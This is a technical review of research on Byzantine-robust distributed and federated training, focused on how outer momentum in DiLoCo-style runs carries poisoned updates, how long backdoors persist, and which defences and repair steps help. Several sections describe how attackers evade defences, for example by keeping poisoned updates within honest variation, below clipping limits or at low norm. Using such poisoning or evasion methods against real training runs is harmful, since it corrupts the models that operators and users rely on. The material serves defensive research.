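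Xu and colleagues also tried Nesterov momentum with a plain average on MNIST, with 40% malicious workers. Under Fall of Empires, accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing, as expected, because the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 times the honest one. Under sign-flipping, the average should shrink to 0.2 times the honest one, which is equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Training still collapsed near the end, which the definition of the attack doesn't explain.

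#### Varying the momentum and the step size

In a separate MNIST test, Xu and colleagues held the step size at 0.01 and varied β from 0.5 to 0.999. Values up to 0.7 slowed training, and 0.95 worked best under every attack. At 0.99, accuracy oscillated under sign-flipping, and at 0.999, accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of random guessing in every setting.

The effective rate rises from 0.02 to 10 over this range, so the test changes the total step size along with the length of the memory. A second test suggests that the total step size matters a great deal. With β fixed at 0.95 and 40% malicious workers, step sizes of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Accuracy under sign-flipping was clearly lower at 0.03, and training collapsed at 0.05, where the effective rate is 1, the same as in the oscillating run with β = 0.99. A rate that is safe with honest workers may therefore be too high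 under attack.

Xu and colleagues tested three schedules for lowering β from 0.95 during training on Sentiment140. Two reduced it to zero, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. The third cut it by a fifth whenever the length of the combined gradient changed abruptly. All three damped the oscillations late in training, and the cosine schedule also raised late accuracy under all three attacks. With the step size fixed, lowering β from 0.95 to zero also cuts the effective learning rate twentyfold, so an ordinary learning-rate decay might have worked just as well.

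#### Unequal data and failed rules

Worker-side momentum lost its advantage when the workers had different data. On CIFAR-10 under sign-flipping, one heavy-ball variant did better with momentum at the server than at the workers, by 5.9 percentage points with 20% malicious workers and 6.7 points with 30%. Xu and colleagues added an attack called *mimic*, in which all malicious workers copy one unusual honest worker. Under this attack, Byrd-NAFL beat the second-best method by 13.8 and 10.2 points. Results on MNIST were less consistent, and a worker-side method did best under sign-flipping with 30% malicious workers.

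These results agree with the theory that worker momentum removes noise but not lasting differences between workers. They also matter for DiLoCo over the internet, where participants may train on different data.

Some aggregation rules failed under attack even with server momentum. Xu and colleagues tried four subtler attacks on MNIST, including A Little Is Enough and *inner product manipulation*. Krum's accuracy collapsed under the first of these. Under the second, it stayed at chance level for about 700 steps and then reached only about 85%. The trimmed mean's accuracy collapsed under both. Only centred clipping reached high accuracy under all four attacks. There were no matching runs at β = 0, so the results cannot show whether momentum worsened these failures, delayed them or had no effect.

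In one variant, each worker took five steps between communications, which is closer to DiLoCo. The plain average failed under Fall of Empires and sign-flipping. The median, the geometric median and Krum all avoided collapse, although Krum levelled off at about 90%. This is encouraging for a robust version of DiLoCo, but DiLoCo's workers take 24 to 500 steps per round, and the pseudo-gradients of a language model may differ much more than those of a digit classifier after five steps.

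### Momentum kept by the workers

Worker-side momentum has a longer experimental record. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that it helped some robust aggregation rules against the attacks A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires. Farhadkhani and colleagues extended this to more rules and attacks in 7,560 training runs on three image data sets. Their main comparison used five malicious workers, out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, with the momentum coefficient β set to 0 or 0.99.

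With β = 0.99, the rules that satisfied the resilience condition reached accuracies similar to those of honest training under all four attacks, but with β = 0 they could fail badly, most visibly against the A Little Is Enough attack. The workers stored weighted averages and the learning rate stayed fixed, so raising β did not raise the effective learning rate. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of memory than the MNIST test of server momentum is.

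Momentum did not help every rule. One rule that does not meet the resilience condition did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum. At β = 0.99, centred clipping became stronger against the A Little Is Enough attack but much weaker against label flipping. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that it could do well at β = 0.9. The best value of β therefore depends on the attack, which an operator cannot know in advance.

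#### Small language models

The two tests on language models are recent and small. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 0.4 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Three of the 20 workers were malicious, and each worker had a different stretch of the text. All the methods used momentum. The paper's new method also fixed the length of the server's step, as in the normalized momentum described earlier.

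With normalized momentum, final perplexity was between 10.1 and 10.7 across three attacks and three aggregation rules. With ordinary momentum, it reached 11.7 in one test where malicious workers reversed their gradients. Normalized momentum did not do better in every configuration, and the differences were modest given that perplexity started above 60.

Bolatov and colleagues varied β only on MNIST, with very uneven data and malicious workers that reversed their gradients. Values from 0.9 to 0.99 consistently performed better than lower ones. The server fixed the length of its steps, so a higher β did not lengthen them.

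Malinovsky and colleagues found a different pattern with Byzantine-robust Muon, which also fixes the size of each step. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them malicious, and very uneven data. Under an attack that adapted to the honest messages, accuracy depended on worker momentum as follows:

| Worker momentum β | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% |
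| 0.7 | 82.7% |
| 0.9 | 74.0% |
| 0.97 | 51.0% |

Momentum of 0.9, the usual value, was barely better than no momentum, and 0.97 was far worse. At 0.97, the average gradient in a worker's message is about 32 rounds old, which is a long delay in a 500-round run. The test supports giving workers some memory of past gradients, but also shows that the penalty for delay in the convergence proofs can outweigh the reduction in noise.

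Their language model had 38 million parameters and learned to predict short children's stories one byte at a time. Seven honest workers and two malicious ones trained it for 1,200 rounds, and the server combined their messages with an approximation of the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. The table shows perplexity per byte, where lower is better.

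| Method | No attack | Strong directional attack | Strong sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| Normalized steps | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
| AdamW at the server | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Muon with worker momentum | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

AdamW received raw gradients from the workers and kept its running averages at the server, after aggregation. Its comparison with Muon is therefore the closest thing to a test of momentum placement in a language model. Muon did better throughout, but most of the gap was present without an attack. The directional attack raised Muon's loss by 0.033 and AdamW's by 0.039, and Malinovsky and colleagues describe this difference as small and uncertain. The two optimizers also shape their steps differently, so even a larger difference would not have shown which placement is safer.

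### When attackers adapt to the defence

Several of these attacks were too weak to test a defence properly. In twelve of Malinovsky and colleagues' original image tests under attack, a plain average did at least as well as the approximate geometric median. The researchers then let the attacker try four candidate messages against the defence in each round and send the most harmful one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with the average and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median, so the defence helped, but the model still lost more than half of its accuracy.

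Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked worker-side momentum in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*. The server in their test averages the tightest cluster of worker momentums, the rule with the best resilience coefficient in Farhadkhani and colleagues' analysis. This rule has to tolerate as much disagreement as honest workers show. The attackers exploited this by optimizing their messages to stay within that disagreement while still carrying a backdoor.

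The next table shows how often the backdoor worked after training when the attackers knew both the rule and the honest workers' gradients. The workers had similar data on CIFAR-10 but different data on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting from many people.

| Worker momentum β | CIFAR-10, 10% malicious | CIFAR-10, 20% malicious | FEMNIST, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 85% | 91% |
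| 0.9 | 67% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 71% | 92% |

More momentum weakened the attack on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor still worked most of the time at β = 0.99. On FEMNIST, momentum made little difference, which again fits the theory about unequal data. The attack changed accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, so an operator monitoring only that accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious workers and β = 0.9, an older attack that did not adapt to the defence succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 81% for the adapted attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor almost never worked when at most 10% of workers were malicious, but at 20% it worked between 71% and 99% of the time, depending on β.

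Yang and colleagues also tested FLDetector, a defence that predicts each worker's next update from past ones and removes workers that repeatedly deviate from the prediction. The attackers did not tailor their messages to FLDetector and could not see the honest gradients. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked 25% of the time when 5% of workers were malicious, and 84% of the time when 20% were. Keeping a history of each worker helps expose attackers that behave unusually, but these attackers had made their updates look ordinary.

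Their version of centred clipping limited each gradient's distance from zero rather than from the previous aggregate, so the experiments test the length limit without the memory. With a limit of 10 and 10% malicious workers, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 66% to 11%. A limit of 0.1 protected Fashion-MNIST almost completely, but with that limit the CIFAR-10 model reached only 12% even without an attack. If a DiLoCo operator clipped pseudo-gradients, a limit strict enough to contain an attacker may also stop honest workers from improving the model.

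### Attacks in a single round

Attacking in every round is a poor way to look for a momentum tail. In the quadratic model, a constant push shifts the final weights by the same distance whatever the momentum. Final accuracy would also miss the tail of a single poisoned round. In the MNIST runs with β = 0.95, a malicious update at step 1,000 of 2,000 would be almost gone from the buffer by step 1,200, and honest workers would have 800 more steps to repair the damage. To see the tail, researchers have to stop the attack and measure the model after each round.

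Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one attacker insert a backdoor in a single round, then followed the model for another 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% at once and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Even a fairly weak backdoor in the word-prediction model stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Their server's update rule has no momentum term, so the backdoor must have persisted because the honest workers corrected it slowly.

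The choice of backdoor affected how long it lasted. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall worked better than one triggered by green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that green cars were closer to the honest participants' data, so honest updates were more likely to overwrite that backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (2022) similarly suggests that backdoors fade because each honest round may change the weights that the attacker relied on, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive over time.

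Later single-round tests found anything from almost no persistence to a great deal:

- In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a new attacker replaced the model every ten rounds. Each backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time at first and almost never by the next attack. On Fashion-MNIST, though, some backdoors were still active 30 rounds after the last attack.
- *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) compared two attacks 120 rounds after a single injection. On traffic signs, one backdoor still worked 57.8% of the time and the other 0.95%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 79.5% and 70.7%.

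With DiLoCo's usual settings, 90% of the uncorrected push arrives within about 20 rounds. Backdoors differ from each other by much more than that, so comparing a paper that used server momentum with one that did not would reveal little about momentum's effect.

The lasting misclassification that Sun and colleagues measured also arose without server momentum, and it persisted even when the server trimmed 80% of the updates. Their own defence works after the attack has succeeded. During local training, each honest worker adds random noise to weights whose gradients barely change between steps, because an attack can persist in those weights. This defence removed the misclassification within one round when workers had similar data and within five when they did not. It might be less effective against a poisoned momentum buffer, which would keep pushing the weights after the workers had undone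 the first displacement.

Longer attacks can leave backdoors that hardly fade. *SPA* (2025) describes an attack over a 100-round window, after which the backdoor kept working more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds, with no defence in place. In *BackFed*, attackers repeatedly replaced two text models over 200 rounds, and the backdoors' success rate stayed above 95% for the next 200 rounds. Momentum with β = 0.9 cannot explain this persistence, because less than a billionth of an update's contribution remains in the buffer after 200 rounds. The backdoors must have settled in directions that honest training does not change.

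*STAIN-FL* (2026) found that the aggregation method, not the attackers' behavior, determined how much a backdoor's success fluctuated after the attack. It compared FedAvg with FedProx, which differ mainly in how the workers train, so the result does not extend to server momentum. No published experiment appears to have measured how long a backdoor lasts with and without server momentum.

In such an experiment with DiLoCo's settings, a backdoor aimed at the final position of the weights should grow stronger for several rounds after the attacker has left, because only 19% of the uncorrected push arrives in the poisoned round. In contrast, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who did not use momentum, saw the backdoor at its strongest immediately after the attack.

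## Experiments on outer momentum without attackers

The outer optimizer applies the same arithmetic to every vector, whoever sent it. Ordinary training also produces bad vectors, through noisy batches, gradient spikes, outdated updates and faulty workers. Experiments with honest workers can therefore show how long a bad vector keeps affecting the weights and which repairs help. They are a poor guide to the worst case, because an attacker can choose the size, direction and timing of a bad vector.

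### Whether a small displacement grows or fades

Sharma and colleagues tested their stability theory on real networks. They continued training a partly trained network in two runs that used the same batches of data but started with slightly different weights, and tracked the squared gap between the runs for 20 outer rounds. Noise that moves both runs equally cancels out, so the gap depends only on how training responds to the initial displacement.

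The experiments used a simple fully connected network and ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10 images, and Pythia language models with 70 million to one billion parameters. By default, a single worker took 14 inner steps per round with a batch size of four.

On the fully connected network, raising β at a fixed outer learning rate could turn a shrinking gap into a growing one, but never the reverse. More inner steps per round made the gap shrink further with 8 or 16 examples per batch, but made it grow with one or two. Adding workers never made the gap grow faster, and in one setting the gap grew with one worker but shrank with two or more. The other networks mostly followed the same pattern. Across all the tests, the theory predicted the order of 244 sets of results, and 241 of these predictions held after both 10 and 20 rounds.

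The growing gaps also affected the training loss. At α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the researchers continued several independent one-worker runs of the CIFAR-10 networks for 400 rounds. The average loss ended above its starting value, and on the fully connected network it roughly tripled. The loss fell normally with two workers, and at α = 0.25 it fell with either one or two. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model improved at every setting over 100 rounds, so training can still make progress while the gap grows.

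In a setting where gaps grow, even a very small malicious displacement could have a lasting effect. Gaps may not grow at DiLoCo's usual α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, because language-model runs use much larger batches and AdamW as the inner optimizer.

The test also leaves out some of an attacker's best options. The displaced run starts with an empty momentum buffer, but a poisoned round changes both the weights and the buffer. Sharma and colleagues chose the starting displacement to exclude directions in which no batch produces a correction. A persistent backdoor would probably use directions close to these.

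### Clearing the buffer at regular intervals

Topollai and colleagues tested limiting outer memory by setting the momentum buffer to zero every few rounds. They trained a 150-million-parameter LLaMA-type model from scratch on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text, using two DiLoCo workers. Each worker took 12,500 AdamW steps in total, with 64 sequences per batch. They varied the outer learning rate from 0.1 to 1.1, β from 0.1 to 0.9, and the round length from 64 to 2,048 inner steps.

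Without resets, runs failed across a clear region of high β values, especially when rounds were long. The best β fell as rounds became longer, and with 2,048 inner steps per round, some high-momentum runs diverged. Heavy-ball momentum failed earlier and more severely than Nesterov momentum. All the workers were honest, so these failures came from the outer optimizer's handling of ordinary pseudo-gradients. In an attack, the harmful contribution could instead come from a single round.

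Clearing the outer momentum buffer every three rounds mainly helped training tolerate a wider range of outer settings. At 512 inner steps per round, it removed most of the failure region, and the best results stayed about as good. These runs have only about 24 outer rounds, so each includes about eight resets.

The paper's comparison of runs with and without resets is less convincing. Topollai and colleagues tuned the settings once, at 128 inner steps per round, which gave an outer learning rate of 0.9 and β = 0.7 for Nesterov. They then varied the reset interval at that β and compared these runs with runs without resets, where β went up to 0.9. The runs with resets gave steadier results, but they also avoided the highest momentum. At 2,048 inner steps per round, a run has only six outer rounds, so a reset interval of seven or more would never take effect.

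They attribute the benefit of resets to the swings described earlier. Resetting the momentum around the time the weights reach their target keeps it from carrying them past that target. The weights swing faster in directions that honest workers correct strongly, and these directions benefit from shorter reset intervals, so no single interval suits the whole model.

The researchers also tried *soft restarts*, which keep part of the old buffer and add some of the current pseudo-gradient. These sometimes gave slightly better results, but the best settings changed with the round length, and the researchers decided the extra tuning wasn't worthwhile. After an attack, a soft restart would also leave part of the attacker's contribution in the buffer.

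#### Which buffer the runs used

Topollai and colleagues' equations define momentum as a weighted average of pseudo-gradients, and one caption labels the heavy-ball runs "EMA", short for exponential moving average. They do not state whether their Nesterov code used the same convention. Kallusky and colleagues use a plain sum in the equations for their outer Nesterov optimizer.

DiLoCo's α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 correspond to a rate of 7 when momentum is a weighted average, which is far outside the range that Topollai and colleagues tested. The same settings would fall inside that range if momentum were a plain sum.

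The results seem to fit a plain sum better. With a weighted average, the highest effective rate in the experiments would be only 1.1, which makes the failures at high β harder to explain. Resets every three rounds would also keep the buffer below 27% of its full strength at β = 0.9, which should severely slow a 24-round run rather than rescue it. This inference does not establish which code the researchers ran.

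#### What a reset would do to a poisoned round

Topollai and colleagues did not test an attack, but the update rule shows how their resets would affect one. The figures in this part are calculations that assume a plain-sum buffer, α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. As before, p is the malicious contribution that survives aggregation.

If honest workers do not correct the damage, p moves the weights by 7p in total without resets. With a reset after every third round, an attack in the first round of a cycle moves them by about 2.4p (1.33p + 0.57p + 0.51p). An attack in the second round moves them by 1.9p and one in the third by 1.3p, because the reset comes sooner.

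Honest updates lose momentum in the same way, so each one moves the weights by an average of 1.9 times its own length, compared with 7 times without resets. In the earlier example, one attacker cancelled six rounds of honest progress. With resets, an attack at a random point in the cycle would still cancel six rounds on average, but an attack immediately after a reset would cancel 7.7. A fixed reset schedule therefore reduces how far an attack moves the weights, but gives a well-timed attack a small relative advantage.

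Lowering β to 0.7 has a similar effect without this timing problem. Every update, honest or malicious, then moves the weights by a total of 2.3 times its length. A well-timed attack does slightly less damage than it does with resets at β = 0.9, and honest workers keep more of their momentum.

Resets also change how quickly honest workers repair the damage. The next table shows the deviation from a clean run, in multiples of p, after an attack in the first round of a cycle. λ is the fraction of an error that honest workers remove in one round.

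| Round | λ = 0.01, no resets | λ = 0.01, resets | λ = 0.1, no resets | λ = 0.1, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 3.82 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 3.94 | 1.85 | −0.68 | 0.11 |
| 31 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 41 | 0.43 | 1.15 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

At λ = 0.1, resets remove the overshoot, and the weights return smoothly to the clean run. At λ = 0.01, resets nearly halve the largest deviation but slow the later recovery, because they also discard the corrections that honest workers have built up in the buffer. By round 41, the run with resets is further from its clean counterpart than the run without resets is from its own.

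### Gradient spikes

A sudden gradient spike resembles a poisoned round more closely than steady noise does. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 steps of ordinary training for language models with 60 million to one billion parameters. Some gradient entries reached about 1,000 times their typical size. Setting the spikes to zero in the smallest model improved its final perplexity.

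They also simulated one large spike in the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of gradients, usually with a decay factor of 0.9, the same as DiLoCo's usual outer momentum. This average took about 50 steps to recover. DiLoCo's outer buffer decays once per round, so the same recovery would take about 50 rounds.

Adam's other running average, of squared gradients, decays much more slowly and was still distorted more than 200 steps after the spike.

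The paper's optimizer, SPAM, shrinks unusually large gradient entries and resets both averages every 500 steps. It lowered perplexity from 34.09 to 30.46 in the smallest model and from 16.13 to 14.66 in the largest. Conventional clipping of the whole gradient lowered it to 33.33 and 15.22. Resetting more often made the results worse, as did leaving out the gradual rise in the learning rate after each reset.

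These results give only limited support for resetting DiLoCo's outer buffer. If spikes occur at random times, on average only about 2% of a spike's contribution to Adam's gradient average would remain at the next reset. With the usual decay factor of 0.999, about 79% of its contribution to the average of squared gradients would remain. The resets therefore probably help mainly by clearing the squared gradients, which DiLoCo's outer Nesterov optimizer does not store.

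The benefit of removing a spike before it enters the average applies more directly to attacks. But an accidental spike stands out because it is large, while an attacker who knows the clipping limit can keep each update just below it and push in the same direction for many rounds.

### Outdated updates

In asynchronous training, the server applies each worker's update as soon as it arrives. By then, other workers may have changed the shared weights, so the update is *stale*. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues, 2024) found that outer momentum made staleness a serious problem in an early asynchronous version of DiLoCo.

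Four workers continued training a 20-million-parameter model. Ordinary synchronous DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 41.35, compared with 44.27 for the asynchronous version. Without outer momentum, asynchronous training did better than synchronous. Adding Nesterov momentum improved both but helped synchronous training much more.

The gap remained when all the workers ran at the same speed. The researchers attributed it to the server applying simultaneous updates one after another instead of averaging them first. Suppose four workers send the same pseudo-gradient g and β is 0.9. If the server averages them and takes one step, they contribute 1.9αg to the change in the weights, compared with 12.1αg over four steps if it applies them one at a time. Lowering the learning rate would not fully restore the original behaviour, because the server would still shrink the old momentum four times instead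 of once.

An asynchronous server of this kind would also give an attacker more influence, because it applies each update at full weight instead of dividing it by the number of workers, as plain averaging does. The update's remaining effect through momentum would fade sooner in wall-clock time, since the momentum buffer decays with every arriving update. A stale update is usually less dangerous than a malicious one of the same norm, because an honest worker computed it to improve a recent version of the model.

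Liu and colleagues found that giving older updates less weight, discarding very old ones, or estimating a correction for their age helped only slightly. Averaging several updates before the Nesterov step closed much of the gap but made early training unstable.

Their own solution, *delayed Nesterov*, takes a small step with each arriving update but waits until N have arrived before adding their average to the momentum buffer. The researchers also gave slower workers fewer inner steps, so that workers finished at similar times. With both changes, perplexity was between 41.09 and 41.27, about as good as synchronous DiLoCo.

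This delay could help defend against attacks, although Liu and colleagues did not propose it for that purpose. A server could inspect the waiting updates and remove a suspicious one before it enters the buffer. The update's small first step would already have moved the weights, but momentum would not carry the update into later steps.

### Filtering faulty workers before the outer step

The most direct test of filtering comes from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *EDiT*, a version of DiLoCo-style training from Ant Group. They wanted to stop low-quality data from causing sudden rises in the loss. Their method acts on the pseudo-gradients before the outer Nesterov step:

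1. Each worker compares the length of its new pseudo-gradient with its own recent history, separately for each part of the model. A length more than three standard deviations above the running average counts as an anomaly, and the method excludes that update.
2. The remaining updates enter a weighted average that gives longer vectors less weight. A vector of length G receives a weight proportional to e^(−G).
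3. The method shortens the combined vector if its length exceeds 10.
4. The outer optimizer adds the result to the momentum buffer and updates the weights.

On a varied data set of uneven quality, all eight DiLoCo workers had loss spikes at the same time and recovered slowly. EDiT corrected individual workers quickly and recovered even when every worker had an abnormal loss. Removing any one of its three protective steps made training less stable and raised perplexity. Removing all three caused visible spikes in the perplexity curve.

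DiLoCo recovered slowly, as expected if bad updates remained in the momentum buffer. But the researchers did not repeat the comparison at β = 0, so they did not separate the effect of momentum from the effect of damage already done to the weights.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a 300-billion-parameter model, describes the same three protective steps. These steps suit accidental faults better than attacks. A malicious vector of normal length passes the anomaly test even if it points in a harmful direction. An attacker could also lengthen its updates gradually, which would raise its own average, the baseline for the test. In the published algorithm, each worker measures its own vector, so a dishonest worker could report a false length.

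The weighted average creates another weakness because it gives less weight to longer vectors. This protects against accidental spikes but lets an attacker gain weight by sending a short vector. If seven honest vectors have length 3 and an attacker sends one of length 1, the attacker receives about 51% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% in a plain average.

The final length limit is more useful because it applies to everything that enters the momentum buffer. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues used α = 0.8 and β = 0.85, which give an effective rate of 5.3. With a limit of 10, one round can move each part of the model by at most about 53 in total if honest workers don't correct any of the movement.

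If EDiT finds that every worker's update is anomalous, it restores the weights from the start of the round and skips the outer optimizer. This keeps the new bad updates out of the momentum buffer but does not remove malicious updates that entered earlier. Because the buffer does not decay during the skipped round, what remains of those earlier updates affects the next normal round as strongly as it would have affected the skipped one.

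### Repairing a run after an attack

These experiments suggest that a server should apply its defenses as early as possible in the update. It should check each worker's message, combine the messages with a robust rule, limit the length of the result, and only then add it to the momentum buffer. If the server clipped only the final change to the weights and stored the original vector in the buffer, an oversized contribution would still affect the weights in later rounds.

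Once p has entered the buffer, filtering later messages no longer helps. The table compares an operator's next options by the total shift p leaves in the final weights, again calculated at α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 without honest correction.

| Action | Immediately after the poisoned round | Four rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 7.0p | 7.0p |
| Lower β to 0.5 | 1.7p | 3.5p |
| Clear the buffer | 1.3p | 3.3p |
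| Restore clean weights but keep the buffer | 5.7p | 3.7p |
| Restore clean weights and clear the buffer | 0 | 0 |
| Restore clean weights and the matching buffer | 0 | 0 |

Clearing the momentum buffer stops a past malicious update from moving the model further, but cannot undo the movement it has already caused. Lowering β has nearly the same effect because the malicious update stored in the buffer then fades faster. Both also weaken the momentum from honest updates. If successive honest pseudo-gradients are equal, the first step after clearing the buffer is 19% of its usual length, and the steps take about 15 rounds to return to 80%.

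Restoring clean weights while keeping the momentum buffer undoes the movement so far, but the next outer step pushes the weights in the attacker's direction again. An operator who sees the model return to normal might therefore think the repair has worked, then see the damage reappear over the next few rounds.

The safest repair is to restore a checkpoint from before the attack that includes both the weights and the outer buffer. The workers should also restore or clear their AdamW state, because gradients computed at the poisoned weights may have changed it. If the checkpoint contains only the model weights, starting with an empty outer buffer removes the attack's remaining momentum but slows training somewhat.

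Clearing the momentum buffer or lowering β helps only if the operator finds the attack soon enough. After 44 rounds, less than 1% of p remains in the buffer, so either step would do almost nothing. By then, a backdoor is already in the weights, and the operator must either return to a much older checkpoint or train the behaviour out of the model.

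## What large training runs over the internet have done

Restoring weights and clearing buffers is straightforward when one operator controls every machine. In training over the internet, the machines belong to many people, some of whom may be strangers to the operator. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare their run with two earlier ones that admitted only approved participants. The three runs also differ in what they carry from one round to the next.

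| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Participants | Approved | Approved | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Inner steps per round | 100 | 1 | 30 |
| Carried between rounds | Shared outer momentum | Momentum on each worker | Unsent changes on each worker |

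### INTELLECT-1

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in October and November 2024. Thirty providers on three continents contributed computers, and up to 14 nodes trained at once. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the run used DiLoCo with an outer learning rate of 0.7 and Nesterov momentum of 0.9. Most of the calculations above use these settings.

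The inner steps of each round took about 38 minutes, and merging took a median of almost eight minutes when nodes on all three continents participated. At that pace, a poisoned round would have needed about 15 hours to produce 90% of its total effect on the model if nothing corrected it.

Every node kept its own copy of the outer optimizer's state, so a malicious participant could have read the momentum buffer directly. Every node would have had to clear its copy to remove poison from the buffer, because clearing only some copies would have made the nodes' weights drift apart.

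The nodes merged their pseudo-gradients by passing partial sums around a ring. This saves bandwidth, but taking a median of the workers' updates or checking each one requires the separate vectors. When the system compressed messages to eight bits, it clipped values more than six standard deviations from the mean of each block of weights. An attacker could get around this limit by scaling up every value in a block, which also increases the block's standard deviation.

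The most serious disruption that Jaghouar and colleagues describe was a fault in which four of twelve nodes dropped out at once. Training became less stable, and the team resumed from a checkpoint.

### Psyche Consilience and DeMo

Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network with an optimizer derived from DeMo (Decoupled Momentum). Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, designed it to reduce communication while still exchanging updates at every step:

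1. Each worker adds its new gradient to its own momentum buffer.
2. It applies a frequency transform similar to the one in JPEG image compression, and sends only the strongest components.
3. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its buffer.
4. The system adds up the messages and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every weight moves by the same small amount.

The combined update does not enter a shared buffer, so a false message changes the weights in only one step unless the worker sends it again.

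An honest worker's buffer can still preserve a bad gradient. Peng and colleagues use a default decay of 0.999 per step, so an unsent component takes about 690 steps to halve. They also found that training improved when workers subtracted from the buffer only 20% of what they had sent. A worker would then keep sending a component that stayed among the strongest, for a total of about five times its original size. Taking the sign limits how far each of these messages can move a weight.

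Psyche's software can also reduce the messages themselves to signs, which stops a worker from gaining influence by sending huge values, though the worker could still choose harmful components. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls practical verification of workers' results an open problem. The company's approach is to give two nodes the same work and compare their results, but honest results also differ slightly. Nous Research says only experiments can establish how much an attacker could achieve by staying within those differences.

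### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues published their report on Covenant-72B in March 2026. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, about 24 submitted an update in each round, and about 17 of these entered the merge. Participants did not need approval, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

In each round, workers trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The outer step was

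θ_{t+1} = θ_t − αΔ_t,

where Δ_t is the average of the selected updates. There is no momentum term. At the run's usual rate of α = 1, a malicious contribution p would move the weights by p in its own round, and the outer optimizer would add nothing later. With INTELLECT-1's settings, the total push would be 7p.

Honest updates lose the same amplification, but after excluding the attacker and restoring the previous weights, operators would have no poisoned outer momentum buffer to clear.

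After about 110,000 inner steps, or roughly 3,700 rounds, the loss and several other measures began to plateau. The team lowered α to 0.65, which Lidin and colleagues (2026) say helped. The size of the benefit is unknown because there was no parallel run at the old rate. The cut would have made any later poisoned update 35% smaller, but it would also have slowed the correction of earlier damage, as the theory of decaying outer rates predicts.

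### Error feedback as a different kind of memory

Covenant-72B did have a memory between rounds, but each worker kept its own. Its optimizer, SparseLoCo, has every worker send only the largest 64 of each 4,096 entries and save the rest for later. This is *error feedback*. If P_i is worker i's pseudo-gradient and e_i its stored remainder, the worker computes

s_i = Q(Top-k(βe_i + P_i))

e_i ← βe_i + P_i − s_i

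and sends s_i. Top-k selects the largest entries, and Q rounds them to two bits each. The decay β was 0.95 in this run.

Suppose a worker's training changes weight A by 1.0 and weight B by 0.6 in every round, and the worker can send only one of them. Ignoring the rounding, it proceeds like this:

| Round | Stored and new change to A | Stored and new change to B | Sent | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
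| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | A: 1.00 | B: 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.17 | B: 1.17 | A: 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.60 | A: 1.95 | B: 0.60 |

Momentum keeps reapplying a change after it has reached the weights, while error feedback holds a change back until it is large enough to send, then stops storing it.

A malicious worker could use its own store to spread an attack over time. Sending a false change to every weight would take 64 rounds, because each message carries 1/64 of the entries. If the worker followed the prescribed decay, the last part would shrink to about 4% of its original size, but it could save an undecayed copy. The store gives the attacker no new power, because the worker could send any message without one. Each part would also have to pass that round's checks. Unlike poison in a shared buffer, the attack would stop once the validator excluded the worker.

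Error feedback can also prolong the effects of an accident. If an honest worker trains on corrupted data, it may send part of the resulting change and store the rest. The unsent part halves about every 13.5 rounds, or five hours at Covenant-72B's pace.

Restoring clean weights after an attack would not fully reset an open run. While the weights are displaced, honest workers compute corrections and store the parts they cannot yet send. If they sent these stored corrections after the restoration, they would push the clean weights away from the attacker's direction. The operator would have to ask every participant to clear its store, and could not check directly whether they all had.

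### Why SparseLoCo has no outer momentum

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) dropped outer momentum in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* for reasons of model quality and communication, not security. Sending only the largest entries of each update worked badly with DiLoCo's usual outer step. They suspect that momentum preserved the directions of those entries, which then dominated later updates.

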